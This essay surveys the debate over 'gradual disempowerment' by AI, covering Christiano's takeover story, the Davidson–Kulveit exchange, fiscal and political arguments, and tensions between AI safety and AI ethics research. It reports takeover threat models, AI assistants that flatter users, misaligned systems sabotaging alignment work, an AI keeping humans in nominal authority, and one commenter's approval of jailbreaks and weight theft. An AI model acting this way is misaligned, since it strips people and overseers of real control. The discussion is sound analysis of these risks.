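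A reader could therefore finish the Vox article without learning that Christiano's story contains a takeover. The essay itself is partly to blame, because it opens by rejecting the stock image of a malicious AI. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, told Christiano that this sort of phrasing systematically misled people into thinking that no robot army ever seizes control. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about how the story ends. He admitted that "influence" probably gave people the wrong idea and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He did expect a robot takeover, perhaps about a year after things went badly wrong.

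He had reasons besides embarrassment for his emphasis. By the time robots are killing people, it is far too late to act, so he wrote about the period when people could still have done something. He also thought readers who picture murderous robots underestimate the problem. They assume the task is to give an AI an objective that stops it from killing everyone, which he considers the less difficult part, and they become optimistic about solutions he thinks are totally inadequate.

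The comparison supports Ngo on one point, since a researcher wrote a story with a takeover in it and an interested journalist passed it on without one. The evidence on motives is thin. Christiano himself couldn't tell whether Vox's misreading had led to its gentle framing or the other way around.

The article is a weak example of cover, because Matthews wasn't defending a research program or claiming a place in AI safety, and Ngo didn't name anyone who had used the article to do so. Another of Ngo's examples fits better. Sam Altman, who has a large stake in building AI, has used an idea from safety research to defend building it quickly. He has justified racing toward human-level AI by arguing that a slow takeoff, meaning a gradual rise from that level to far greater abilities, is safer than a fast one. Ngo still didn't conclude that people should have stopped debating takeoff speeds. He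 considers some misuse of ideas unavoidable and wants researchers to watch for the ideas most prone to it.

The Vox case also has to be adapted to apply to gradual disempowerment, because Matthews left out a takeover and the 2025 paper has no coordinated takeover. The equivalent would be an article that described the vanishing jobs and unresponsive governments but left out the claim that people could never recover their influence and might die out. Its readers would learn about a serious social problem but not why alignment researchers had written about it.

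### When people with other concerns adopt the term

Jackson Wagner, commenting on Ngo's post, was more worried about people whose main interest is AI's present harms. Any account of gradual disempowerment has to discuss things like layoffs and manipulative media, because the process is supposed to happen through them. Those topics attract people who mostly want to talk about the harms themselves. If these people adopt the term, they may draw resources away from existential risk, including the existential version of gradual disempowerment.

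This is the distraction argument made against AI ethics, which Häggström found to be less common than the reverse. It also differs from Ngo's argument, although one reader thought he meant it. Ngo's original post was about cover for people who already describe their work as AI safety, especially inside AI companies.

Wagner's concern conflicts with the bridge view. If an ethics researcher began writing about gradual disempowerment, supporters of the bridge view would see a success and Wagner would see a warning sign. Only the researcher's later work could show who was right. A professor with a grant to study labor takes nothing from alignment by changing vocabulary. Alignment loses only if funders who meant to support work on existential risk pay for work on present harms because it carries a familiar label, or if people already in AI safety switch subjects. Nobody in the discussion cited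 a case of either.

There is better evidence that the term's meaning has loosened. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* reports that many people now take the term to be mainly about deskilling, the loss of abilities such as critical thinking as people defer to AI. The co-author who wrote it doesn't fully accept this concern or see why it would have to end in total disempowerment. Yet the same list includes "it's capitalism" as a decent rough version of the argument, useful with people who already think that society treats human beings as disposable. It also allows that gradual disempowerment may be under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics. Someone trying to connect alignment with ethics and policy would choose these starting points, but they also let a critic of advertising adopt the term without changing their views or their work.

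People in AI safety use "gradual disempowerment" loosely too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complains in *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment* that writers often mean any scenario in which humans lose power over time, while many readers think of the much more specific argument in the paper. He worries about a "conflationary alliance", in which people mean different things by a term and so overestimate how much they agree. He proposes calling the broad sense "disempowerment which is gradual".

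Commenters were skeptical of that remedy. One expected the literal meaning to prevail over the paper's intended one. Another pointed out that even the longer phrase leaves open how many years count as gradual and how much power people must lose, so writers will always need to clarify. Both are probably right about the wording, but Greenblatt's underlying worry remains. An open letter against gradual disempowerment could collect signatures from people who fear extinction and from people who dislike chatbots in schools, and the organizers might mistake the total for support of either cause.

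### How the issue could come to belong to one party

Another commenter under Ngo's post went further than Wagner, arguing that newcomers would at best use up resources and at worst make gradual disempowerment a partisan issue, with one party in favor of disempowering humans and the other against. The party against it would then become useless because of "omnicause dynamics", the commenter's term for activists' tendency to merge separate causes until supporting one means supporting all of them. Voters who disliked the party's other causes would reject the warning about AI too. Within the party, the problem would compete with those causes, and the party's supporters would have little reason to ask whether a proposal addressed permanent loss of control.

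Ngo believes that AI governance has already suffered something similar. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026), he says that the field allied itself with the Democrats in a way that alienated MAGA, Donald Trump's movement, but he makes the remark in passing and gives no details. If he is right, the damage doesn't depend on slow-risk arguments in particular, and a campaign about takeover could cause it too. Slow-risk arguments may still be more exposed, since American parties already have positions on labor and corporate power.

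However, the argument isn't exclusive to the left. The co-author who offers the capitalism version adds that governments as well as companies could turn on people they no longer need. According to the post, people on the right often fear the state more than business, and communist governments have killed millions of their own citizens. A conservative could therefore reach the paper's conclusion through distrust of government. The argument's political appeal would depend heavily on whether the best-known campaigners repeated the part about companies or the part about governments.

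Human disempowerment has at least one articulate defender in Matthew Barnett, a founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labor. On the day Kulveit and colleagues announced their paper, he asked them whether gradual, peaceful disempowerment might be good from an impartial point of view. He argued that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people regret the aristocracy's loss of power in the Industrial Revolution.

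Barnett expanded on this in a discussion in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. He objects to AI systems seizing power by force, but expects it would be good, or at least neutral, for people to transfer power to them willingly through law and trade. In his view, people could then live on welfare, investments, gifts and the few jobs for which customers prefer a human. One commenter replied that AI systems could outcompete people legally and end up owning everything, including the rights to all the water.

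Barnett is only one person, and his position appeals to few people as he states it. A politician would more likely promise growth and medical cures and not mention the transfer of power. But his example complicates the claim that softer language is to blame, because he is equally willing to defend what he calls a peaceful AI takeover.

### A name for a threat and a name for a field

Ngo originally proposed dropping the term. He groups his own related research under headings such as "understanding intelligence" and "understanding power", and thought this more productive than creating a movement around a class of threats. Kulveit replied that a subject and a threat differ in kind. An economist who gave up the word "inflation" and spoke only of "economics" would soon have to invent another word for rising prices or stop thinking about them. Kulveit thought either course would be unhealthy here.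 He added that "understanding power" was fine as a heading for some of Ngo's essays but useless for getting people to work together.

He also denied that there was much of a movement. The paper's title would in many ways have been an easier brand, but its authors use the label "post-AGI civilizational equilibria" when they try to support research on the problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly what people can, and the label refers to the kinds of society that could last once it exists. Campaigners against biased hiring software are unlikely to adopt the label, which partly answers Wagner's concern, but few legislators are likely to use it either.

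Ngo gave the authors credit for this and softened his position. He agreed that avoiding the term altogether would be too strong, and that "understanding power" was far from an adequate replacement. He would use "gradual disempowerment" for the specific threat, but not as a label for a group of people or ideas. This is close to what Kulveit says the authors already do, though neither Ngo nor Kulveit can control what journalists and funders call the group.

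Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested replacing "gradual disempowerment" with "inexorable disempowerment" on a call about what "gradual" brings to mind. "Gradual" can suggest that the process is mild or leaves plenty of time, and Mowshowitz puts the word in quotation marks. "Inexorable" removes that reassurance but suggests that nothing can be done. Kulveit would have trouble adopting it, because in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* he attacks Mechanize for treating the automation of labor as inevitable and argues that a civilization can become better at choosing which technologies to build.

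Ngo proposes a research field organized around empowering humans. He thinks it could address both takeover and gradual disempowerment, and compares it to ambitious work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which would be useful whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Researchers could join without choosing which threat to work on. Someone uneasy about takeover could still avoid the subject, but a method for keeping people in control would have to work against both systems that resist control and employers who no longer need staff. Kulveit already uses similar language, describing a race between people building "human-empowering AI" and people trying to make human labor worthless.

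The proposal still lacks detail, and Ngo acknowledges that somebody would have to develop it. One critic asked Kulveit how human-empowering AI would work and thought it less feasible than a friendly superintelligence. Ngo expects such a field to be less prone to capture, but it is hard to see why, since a company that sells chatbots can claim to empower its users much more comfortably than it can claim to prevent their disempowerment.

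It is also unclear whether people would use the power well. The co-author who listed the ten ways compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars per press, with a 1% chance of destroying the world. A commenter replied that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, everyone would call it a safety problem and try to take away their power. When humans press them, "gradual disempowerment" suggests keeping humans in power. The commenter would rather find out why people behave so dangerously and make them safer.

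Another commenter under the same post, who worries about power, now judges measures by whether they spread or concentrate the power that comes from AI. This person therefore no longer objects to jailbreaks, which get around a model's safeguards, or to people smuggling a model's weights out of a company. The commenter expected most readers of the forum to disagree. A researcher who fears takeover would see a powerful model outside its developer's control as close to the worst case.

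## Is gradual disempowerment a distinct problem or a familiar one?

The dilution view assumes that gradual disempowerment is a distinct problem. If the gradual-disempowerment argument only restates older worries about misaligned AI, dictatorship and inequality, nothing is lost by explaining it in terms of labor policy or AI ethics. But if it identifies a danger that those worries miss, a policymaker could act on the familiar version and leave that danger in place.

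Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument don't agree on how new the problem is. In one online exchange, a critic observed that a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy already can't reliably make a company switch off a data center, and that this has little to do with AI. A defender replied that gradual disempowerment seemed more like a continuation of an old trend, in which technologies such as algorithmic trading and marketing help turn money into influence. The defender expected David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, to stress instead that things change once people become redundant.

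### Misaligned AI, or a few people in charge

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, makes the most detailed case that the problem is a familiar one. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that the convincing scenarios either rely on misaligned AI or end in power concentration. He had not heard a scenario that works without misalignment, leaves no human elite in control, and is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup that uses AI.

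He starts with money, arguing that people may lose their wages, but somebody will still own the factories and data centers, and if AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to human owners. Even if AI systems earned wages, people can build more computers quickly and run more copies, so competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems. The systems would then have little left to save, and governments could tax whatever remained. Humans as a group would own nearly everything, though most people might still end up with very little.

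Davidson reasons similarly about culture. AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but the people with money will decide what sells. People who let AI exploit their weaknesses will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish.

Davidson grants that governments could lose their reason to serve ordinary citizens, but he doesn't see how the people at the top would lose power too. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and if alignment works, each of them can ask a truthful and extremely capable adviser where things are heading. They would learn that they were about to lose power and would have strong reason to make a deal with one another. Davidson guesses that scenarios in which alignment works and all humans still lose power are about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

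Commenters under the paper's announcement had raised similar objections. One doubted the argument would hold if developers could make each AI system follow its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Another thought power concentration was more likely and wished the paper's scenarios were more concrete. A co-author replied that the slow process was interesting partly because it could make a takeover more likely, which brings the argument closer to the risk that critics say is hard to distinguish from it. Still unconvinced, the commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from campaigning against a government that built gold statues to AI gods while people starved. The commenter wanted a simple story, even a caricature, in which every step is plausible and no human ends up in charge.

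Even if gradual disempowerment reduces to power concentration, that would be little comfort to anyone outside the few dozen people holding the power. Davidson himself says the route matters. In a coup, somebody sets out to seize power, whereas in gradual disempowerment elites could let markets run until nobody else had any influence, which laws against coups wouldn't prevent.

### What "aligned" leaves open

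Kulveit replied that the dispute depends on what people mean by "aligned". If it means that an AI does what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he accepts Davidson's conclusion. But if it means little more than intent alignment, he thinks people could gradually lose power to aligned systems, and that this power need not end up with a human elite. Davidson disagreed even under that second definition.

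Intent alignment doesn't settle whom a government's AI would obey. Kulveit expects it to serve the government as an institution, and he thinks Davidson is wrong to assume that a few dozen people control large states and corporations. The head of an organization often serves it more than controls it. If the US government's AI systems served the state in general, officials might end up approving decisions they no longer made. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would be turning into a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee their loss of power and adjust the systems. He also asked why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

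Kulveit uses the British crown as an example of an office that lost its power. The tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. A commenter objected that kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way knowing what had happened to others. The crown shows that an office can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that this happens without a fight.

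One of the paper's authors offered Davidson another explanation, that leaders might see the danger and accept it. A ruler could take a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleased with the ruler's domain afterward. Rivals would then have to make similar bargains or fall behind. The author's main objection was that safe AI will probably perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition will stop people from using alignment methods they already have. Davidson can fairly call the result misalignment, but inventing the methods wouldn't have been enough to prevent it. Someone would also have had to reduce the loss in performance, or persuade competitors to accept it together.

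Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who debated Krueger's framing, could argue either side. The optimistic argument is that people don't want disasters, and an AI that follows their wishes will tell them how to avoid one. The pessimistic argument is that people also wish not to question their beliefs or upset the status quo, and an AI can follow those wishes faithfully until its user is ruined. An AI that made its users wiser would avoid this, but only by changing what they want, which makes it less clear that they are in control.

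*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a related problem that doesn't involve competition. It argues that a single AI with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare would still find it rational to leave people with authority in name only, because human overrides would interfere with that goal. The paper compares the outcome to Tocqueville's mild, provident power that keeps citizens in perpetual childhood. If this is right, competition is only one way to reach the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But one could reply that a goal isn't correctly specified if it ignores people's interest in governing themselves, which would make this another case of misalignment.

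Davidson does find one version distinctive, in which AI is aligned well enough not to seek power but not well enough to be truthful or represent people's interests. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies selling assistants that flatter their users and play down distant dangers, while people who insist on honest assistants become a shrinking minority. He likens the general idea to the first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, but doubts that such partial alignment would last, because people would put millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. Fairly trustworthy systems would make progress, and badly misaligned ones might sabotage the work, which is the usual takeover problem. Davidson allows for a third possibility, in which researchers solve the technical problem but society doesn't choose truthful AI, so better alignment research would not help much.

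### Doubts about the broader category

Someone who once helped to explain structural risk has raised a similar doubt about it. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author recommended treating structure as a perspective rather than a fixed list of risks. For any risk, one can ask how incentives lead even competent, well-meaning people to cause harm. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, because incentives could contribute to all of it.

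The co-author later told a reader that sorting risks this way mostly added unnecessary and confusing abstraction. Things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and nobody can say exactly when a risk is "mostly" one of them. The reader thought lawyers had a better scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accident.

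That scale fits the engineers who switched off the emergency brake in Uber's car. It fits much less well when an employer lawfully replaces staff with reliable software. The employer intends the layoffs but can't control how thousands of similar decisions change the relationship between a government and its citizens. The co-author's doubt is a good reason not to argue over which risks are structural, but it doesn't refute the claim that people have influence partly because institutions need them.

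### The shell game

Kulveit thinks that people avoid this claim by playing a "shell game", in which they see the problem in the system they study but assume that another system still works. An economist may agree that wages will disappear, but expect the state to redistribute income. A political scientist may agree that the state will have less reason to do so, but expect the country's culture to restrain the state.

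Davidson's reasoning partly fits this description. He expects people to keep their influence over culture because they will have money, and to have money because they will own property. Kulveit answered that property depends on a state to enforce it, so people would have to rely more on the state. Davidson asked how they could, given that property already depends completely on the state. Another participant, answering on Kulveit's behalf, pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Wages therefore limit the damage a single failure of the state can do.

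Kulveit also disputes that buyers control culture, since culture largely determines what buyers want. He gives the example of people in India and Pakistan with very little money whose anonymous social media accounts influence what some of the richest Americans think. Davidson replies that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture, which weakens the comparison.

The shell-game charge doesn't refute Davidson's argument, because his chain of reasons ends with leaders who have truthful AI advisers rather than circling back to its start. His argument therefore depends on alignment. He also uses the paper's point about reinforcement against it. If the economy, the state and culture strengthen one another, and all of them start in decent condition, they might keep one another that way.

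To answer him, Kulveit and colleagues need one cause that weakens all the systems together, and the declining need for human work is the obvious candidate. A shared cause can defeat several safeguards at once, just as a flood can knock out both of a building's backup generators if they are in the basement. But experts in one field are sometimes right to rely on another field's institutions, and we can't tell from the comparison with a shell game whether they are right this time.

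### A richer state that needs its workers less

An invented budget illustrates the difference between the familiar concern and the new one. Suppose a state raises 100 a year, 70 of it from taxes on work. After AI takes over most jobs and the economy grows, the state raises 150 a year, only 15 of it from taxes on work.

Someone who works on labor policy would see that many people had lost their wages, which is a serious harm, but also that the state had 50 more to spend on repairing it. The state could retrain people or pay everyone a basic income.

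The disempowerment argument is about the share of revenue that comes from work, which has fallen from 70% to 10%. Before automation, a general strike that stopped all taxes on work would have cut the state's revenue from 100 to 30, and few governments could survive that for long. After automation, the same strike would cut it from 150 to 135, which is still more than the state's whole budget before automation. Even if the state handed out all of the extra 50, it could ignore workers just as easily.

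Taxing what people buy might not help much either. If citizens live on payments from the state, a tax on their spending only gives the state back some of its own money.

In practice, revenue might not grow like this. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union, where governments tax labor more heavily than capital. In the paper's main scenario, automation raises economic output by 12% but moves income toward capital. Automating more of the public sector then increases fiscal pressure in the EU as a whole and in all but two member states. The pressure is worse if foreign investors own the new capital, because much of their income escapes tax. The paper's estimates are probably too low, since they leave out the taxes governments would lose and the benefits they would pay if automation reduced employment.

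If the invented state's revenue fell to 90 instead of rising to 150, and 15 still came from work, work would supply about 17% of revenue. The state would need its workers much less than before and would also have less to give them. The familiar concern and the disempowerment concern would then lead to the same conclusion. They lead to different conclusions only if the state becomes good at taxing AI.

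Lucas Irwin and colleagues at Oxford propose a way to do that in *Position*, a 2026 conference paper. They want governments to collect a percentage of what AI companies bill for tokens, the small units of text used to price their models. They present the tax as a remedy for several economic risks, including fiscal crises, falling living standards and gradual disempowerment. Yet they also argue that states living on taxes from AI will lose their incentive to look after citizens, and a successful token tax would help to create such a state. They answer that governments should pass the tax early, while they still have a reason to. That could protect people's incomes for a time, but it wouldn't give a later government a reason to keep paying them.

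The example therefore shows something the familiar terms leave out. But losing this kind of leverage might not be disastrous, because people have other ways to make a state serve them.

### Votes, shares and oil

Democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, who vote, and on children, whose parents vote, though both groups pay little or no tax on work. A group evidently doesn't have to be productive for a government to look after it. But pensioners and children live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and no democracy has had to function with almost no workers.

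A vote also depends on people to carry it out. Officials count it, courts uphold the result and soldiers obey the winner, so a government that wants to ignore an election needs many of them to go along. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep the vote and their formal authority, but institutions treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. This explains how votes could lose their force but doesn't show that they will. In the exchange about data centers, one participant thought that a supermajority of Americans who cared enough about an issue could still get Congress to pass a law, and that the law would do a lot. As long as that is true, workers' loss of influence isn't permanent just because the government relies less on their taxes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more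 generally that concentrated power doesn't establish permanent disempowerment without an explanation of why the available means of correction fail.

Shares could give people an income that doesn't depend on a job or benefit payments. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the argument that AI will give everyone equally good investment advice, so everyone would earn the same rate of return and today's wealth inequalities would last forever. That would be very unfair, but humans would still own the economy.

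In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge says people could live off their capital, but he doesn't expect this by default in a competitive AI economy, even if humans start out owning everything. Kulveit relies on Millidge's point that investors would struggle to buy a share of the whole economy while technology was transforming it. A fund that holds today's large companies may miss the ones that later become important. In 2025, a participant in the debate with Davidson noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another replied that such rules would keep out AI systems at least as much as people, so the likely winners would be the few humans with access. The critics have the stronger argument here, because trouble buying shares explains why most people would fall behind, but not why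 every human owner would.

In the invented state, owners of capital might well pay most of the 135 that doesn't come from work, and the government would have good reason to please them. Widespread ownership would give more people this leverage, but someone with a few shares would have very little of it and would also need courts willing to protect their claim.

Oil-rich countries provide some evidence. Norway already had a long parliamentary tradition, independent courts and little corruption when it discovered oil in 1969, and it still serves its citizens well. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have spent a good deal of their oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in how they are governed. People can therefore receive a decent income from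 a state they have almost no influence over, and a policy that measures only income would miss that lack of influence.

*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* reports that fifteen years after oil production peaked, countries' average democracy score was about nine percentage points higher than the trend would have predicted. This fits the idea that governments listen more when oil money runs short and they need their citizens' taxes. But countries whose production peaked after 1980 account for most of the effect, and democracy was spreading for many other reasons in those years. An average rise of nine points also suggests that oil money is only one influence on how a country is governed.

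A comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series comparing AI with oil, cites the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who wrote in 1997 that economies and institutions shape each other. Norway's history suggests that it matters which comes first, and that established democracies might withstand a sudden change in where their money comes from. However, Norway still needs people to run it, so it hasn't faced the full change that *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. AI also differs from oil because a company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals and can't live off what it has found, so it may have less to spare for people who don't help it compete.

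### Remedies for one concern or both

The distinction matters most when people choose what to do. A New Republic article on AI, worker ownership and unions makes a familiar kind of argument. It quotes a software engineer who now calls himself "more like an AI manager" and oversees agents that write and test the code. The article treats his apparent pride as a political problem, because earlier concentrations of capital led workers to organize, first in the Knights of Labor and later in the CIO. Organizing can still win better terms for people like him, but only while employers need them. Unions could try to use that leverage to secure rights that outlast it, such as shares in the company.

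Limits on AI in government appeal to people with either concern, but for different reasons. Someone worried about unfair decisions may want an official who has to explain them, while someone worried about disempowerment may want the state to keep needing officials even if AI could do the job better. Davidson thinks keeping the state dependent on people could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might govern in their interests far better than they do. A country could require people to staff its courts, army and tax office, and those people could still govern badly.

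How much alignment research would help depends on whether Davidson or Kulveit is right. Davidson expects that leaders with truthful AI advisers could protect human interests, in which case alignment would address most of the disempowerment concern, apart from power concentration. Kulveit expects AI systems to come to serve institutions that don't need people. Alignment would then be necessary but not enough.

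In the table, the familiar concern covers income, treatment at work and corporate power. The disempowerment concern is whether people keep a lasting influence over the institutions that govern their lives.

| Remedy | Familiar concern | Disempowerment concern |
|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | Yes. It replaces lost income. | Little. People still depend on the state's willingness to pay. |
| Antitrust | Yes. It limits the power of large companies. | Partly. It spreads power among more owners, but smaller firms can still replace their staff. |
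| Worker bargaining | Yes. It improves pay and conditions. | For a time. It works while employers need workers. |
| Limits on AI in government | Partly. They keep officials answerable for decisions. | Yes. They keep the state dependent on people, perhaps at the cost of worse decisions. |
| Alignment research | Little. It doesn't replace wages or restrain employers. | Partly. It makes AI more trustworthy, but obedient AI can still replace people. |

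## What AI ethics researchers object to, and whether they were reached

If the bridge view is right, AI ethics researchers should be among the first to accept slow-risk arguments, because they already study corporate power, surveillance and the harm from automated decisions. But they also have objections to AI safety that predate *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the paper answers only some of them.

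### Present harm and the companies behind it

The best-known objection is the distraction argument. In the version Roytburg and Miller describe, the distraction leads to "deferred justice", in which marginalized groups, who suffer most from AI's present harms, have to wait for fairness until someone has dealt with speculative future risks. Surveys can test whether concern about future risks draws attention away from present harms. But part of the objection is about blame, and that part would stand even if there were enough attention for both.

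Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, as an example of ethics researchers rejecting the outlook of AI safety altogether. TESCREAL is an acronym for a group of futurist movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that attention to future existential threats obscures the harm that AI systems have already done. A regulator can fine a company whose software unfairly rejects loan applicants, but can't hold anyone responsible for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

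From this point of view *Gradual Disempowerment* is an improvement, since it starts with firms and governments and addresses layoffs that are happening now. But it blames competition more than any particular employer, and an ethics researcher could fairly ask who lobbied for the rules under which those employers compete. In a 2022 AIES paper on how experts frame AI, H. R. Schopmans observed that talk of AI's inevitability was especially common among experts who stood to gain from government support for AI. That doesn't apply to Kulveit and colleagues, who want to slow the process down, but a company that wants to automate could still use their point about competition as an excuse.

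Kulveit and colleagues also treat the loss of influence as a future problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that concern about lack of recourse, where people have no way to contest an automated decision about them, appears almost entirely in the ethics literature. Someone who has lost benefits through an automated decision and can't find an official to appeal to has already met the unresponsive state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. That experience could make them sympathetic to the argument, but they might also wonder why the problem becomes existential only when it affects everyone else.

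Another objection is that safety researchers overrate the technology. Deborah Raji and colleagues, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), argue that fears about losing control presume systems that work, when deployed systems often don't. The objection applies to slow scenarios too, because software can't make a clerk unnecessary unless it can do the clerk's job. It is much weaker now than in 2022 because AI has improved. Employers can still replace people with software that does the job badly, but *Gradual Disempowerment* has little to do with that harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read the confrontational papers from both fields and conclude that much of the dispute is about how capable AI can become, and less of it is about moral values. Supporters of the bridge view might find that somewhat encouraging, since evidence can change people's minds about what AI can do.

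### Borrowed ideas and borrowed words

Ethics researchers also complain that safety researchers come late to subjects such as power and present them as discoveries. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this is likely when the two groups share conferences without really engaging with each other. Each group can then reinvent the other's concepts without citing or learning from the other's work.

In 2021 Dominic Leggett published *Feeding the Beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity* at AIES. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* cites it alongside Kulveit and colleagues. Kasirzadeh wrote about algorithmic fairness and structural injustice for AIES in 2022. Structural injustice is a term from political philosophy for harm that arises from the ordinary working of institutions, whether or not anyone intends it. The idea is very close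 to structural risk and predates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article.

These examples show that the subjects overlap, but they don't show that anybody took an idea without credit. To show that, a critic would have to list the claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ethics researchers had already made and check what the paper cites for them. Some of its most important claims probably wouldn't be on that list. For example, the idea that a state looks after people because it needs their taxes comes from political science. The stronger reason to complain about missing citations is that people who have spent years studying how institutions ignore the powerless may know which remedies have failed.

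Another objection is that people can adopt their critics' vocabulary to deflect the criticism. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke the other community's concerns as cover while keeping their own methods, priorities and commitments. Ngo has a similar worry, that people at AI companies will talk about gradual disempowerment to avoid the subject of takeover. Ethics researchers fear that the same people will talk about power and participation to avoid giving up any power, and a single company statement could justify both complaints.

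*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to tell absorption from progress. It starts from the premise that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how a language model behaves, and describes a public deliberation whose results the researchers used to align a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class it as combining methods from both fields without engaging much with safety's main concerns. The participants influenced how a model behaves, which most members of the public can't do. But a critic of corporate power would care about the separate question of who decides what the company builds next.

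Safety researchers, for their part, complain that calls for justice or inclusivity may be right but often give an engineer nothing specific to change in a model. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. To an ethics researcher, it explains how absorption happens, because engineers keep the part of a critique they can turn into a method and drop the rest. Sometimes the method itself does harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which reports that techniques for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models against marginalized groups.

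Shared words are a poor guide to shared concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found one paper that uses "alignment" for a relation between gradients, the quantities that guide a model's training, and another that uses it for how closely a model's decisions match people's. They also found that the titles and abstracts of safety papers have grown more similar to those of ethics papers over the years, more than the reverse. That trend would be expected whether the two fields are connecting or one is absorbing the other. The researchers suggest it may instead reflect AI writing tools making all scientific prose sound alike.

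### A reply to the paper itself

All these objections concern AI safety in general. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička responds directly to *Gradual Disempowerment* and to Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. He draws on science and technology studies, one of the fields AI ethics grew out of, but raises none of these objections. He credits the slow scenarios with bringing economics, culture and politics into a subject that had been mostly about machines.

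He objects that they remain technologically deterministic, because they assume that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. He prefers a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He thinks people in the slow scenarios are little more than onlookers, and points out that Kulveit and colleagues' most extreme version leaves them like "cattle in an industrial farm".

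Jedlička doubts that people would be so passive, because they have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers demanded protection from AI in their union negotiations, and a few activists have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Jedlička expects more resistance, partly because the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. He also expects some people to defend AI. Those whose jobs and investments depend on it could become a political bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by the people it has pushed aside.

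These examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The writers could bargain because studios needed scripts, and *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people will lose that kind of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution, a possibility Jedlička thinks they treat too briefly. His argument is strongest for the years before AI can replace the people who would resist.

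He also doubts the paper's claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". He expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results because the European Union protects workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls much of the country's economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that whoever holds back loses out to competitors. How much a region as large as the EU would lose is an empirical question that Jedlička doesn't try to answer.

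He is closer to the paper on permanence than most of its critics are. He accepts that humanity could lose control for good, and that events could follow the slow path for a long time before unrest interrupted them. An AI ethics researcher might still prefer his version to the paper's, because it gives unions, voters and regulators a role.

### Who writes papers with whom

One reply can't show how a field has reacted. Two publication studies examine the relationship between the fields more broadly, but they don't measure the paper's effect on it.

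Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including AIES, FAccT and the largest meetings on machine learning and language processing. They kept every paper that matched at least one keyword from their lists of 114 for safety and 102 for ethics. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to discard papers whose main subject was neither field, which left 6,442 to analyze.

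The same keywords determined the labels. A paper was pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list, pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and mixed if it had matches from both. Authors were labeled the same way, based on all their papers together. Only 609 papers (9.5%) were mixed, but so were 2,328 (51%) of the 4,564 authors in the author network, which includes only people with at least two papers.

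Authors can easily be classified as mixed. The safety list includes "interpretability", "testing" and "honesty", and the ethics list includes "transparency", "misinformation" and "copyright". Someone who had spent years on jailbreaks and then wrote one paper about copyright would qualify. *Gradual Disempowerment* might also qualify, since "loss of control" and "existential risk" are safety keywords and "economic displacement" and "power dynamics" are ethics keywords. The label is based only on the words people used, so many mixed authors may never have engaged with the other field.

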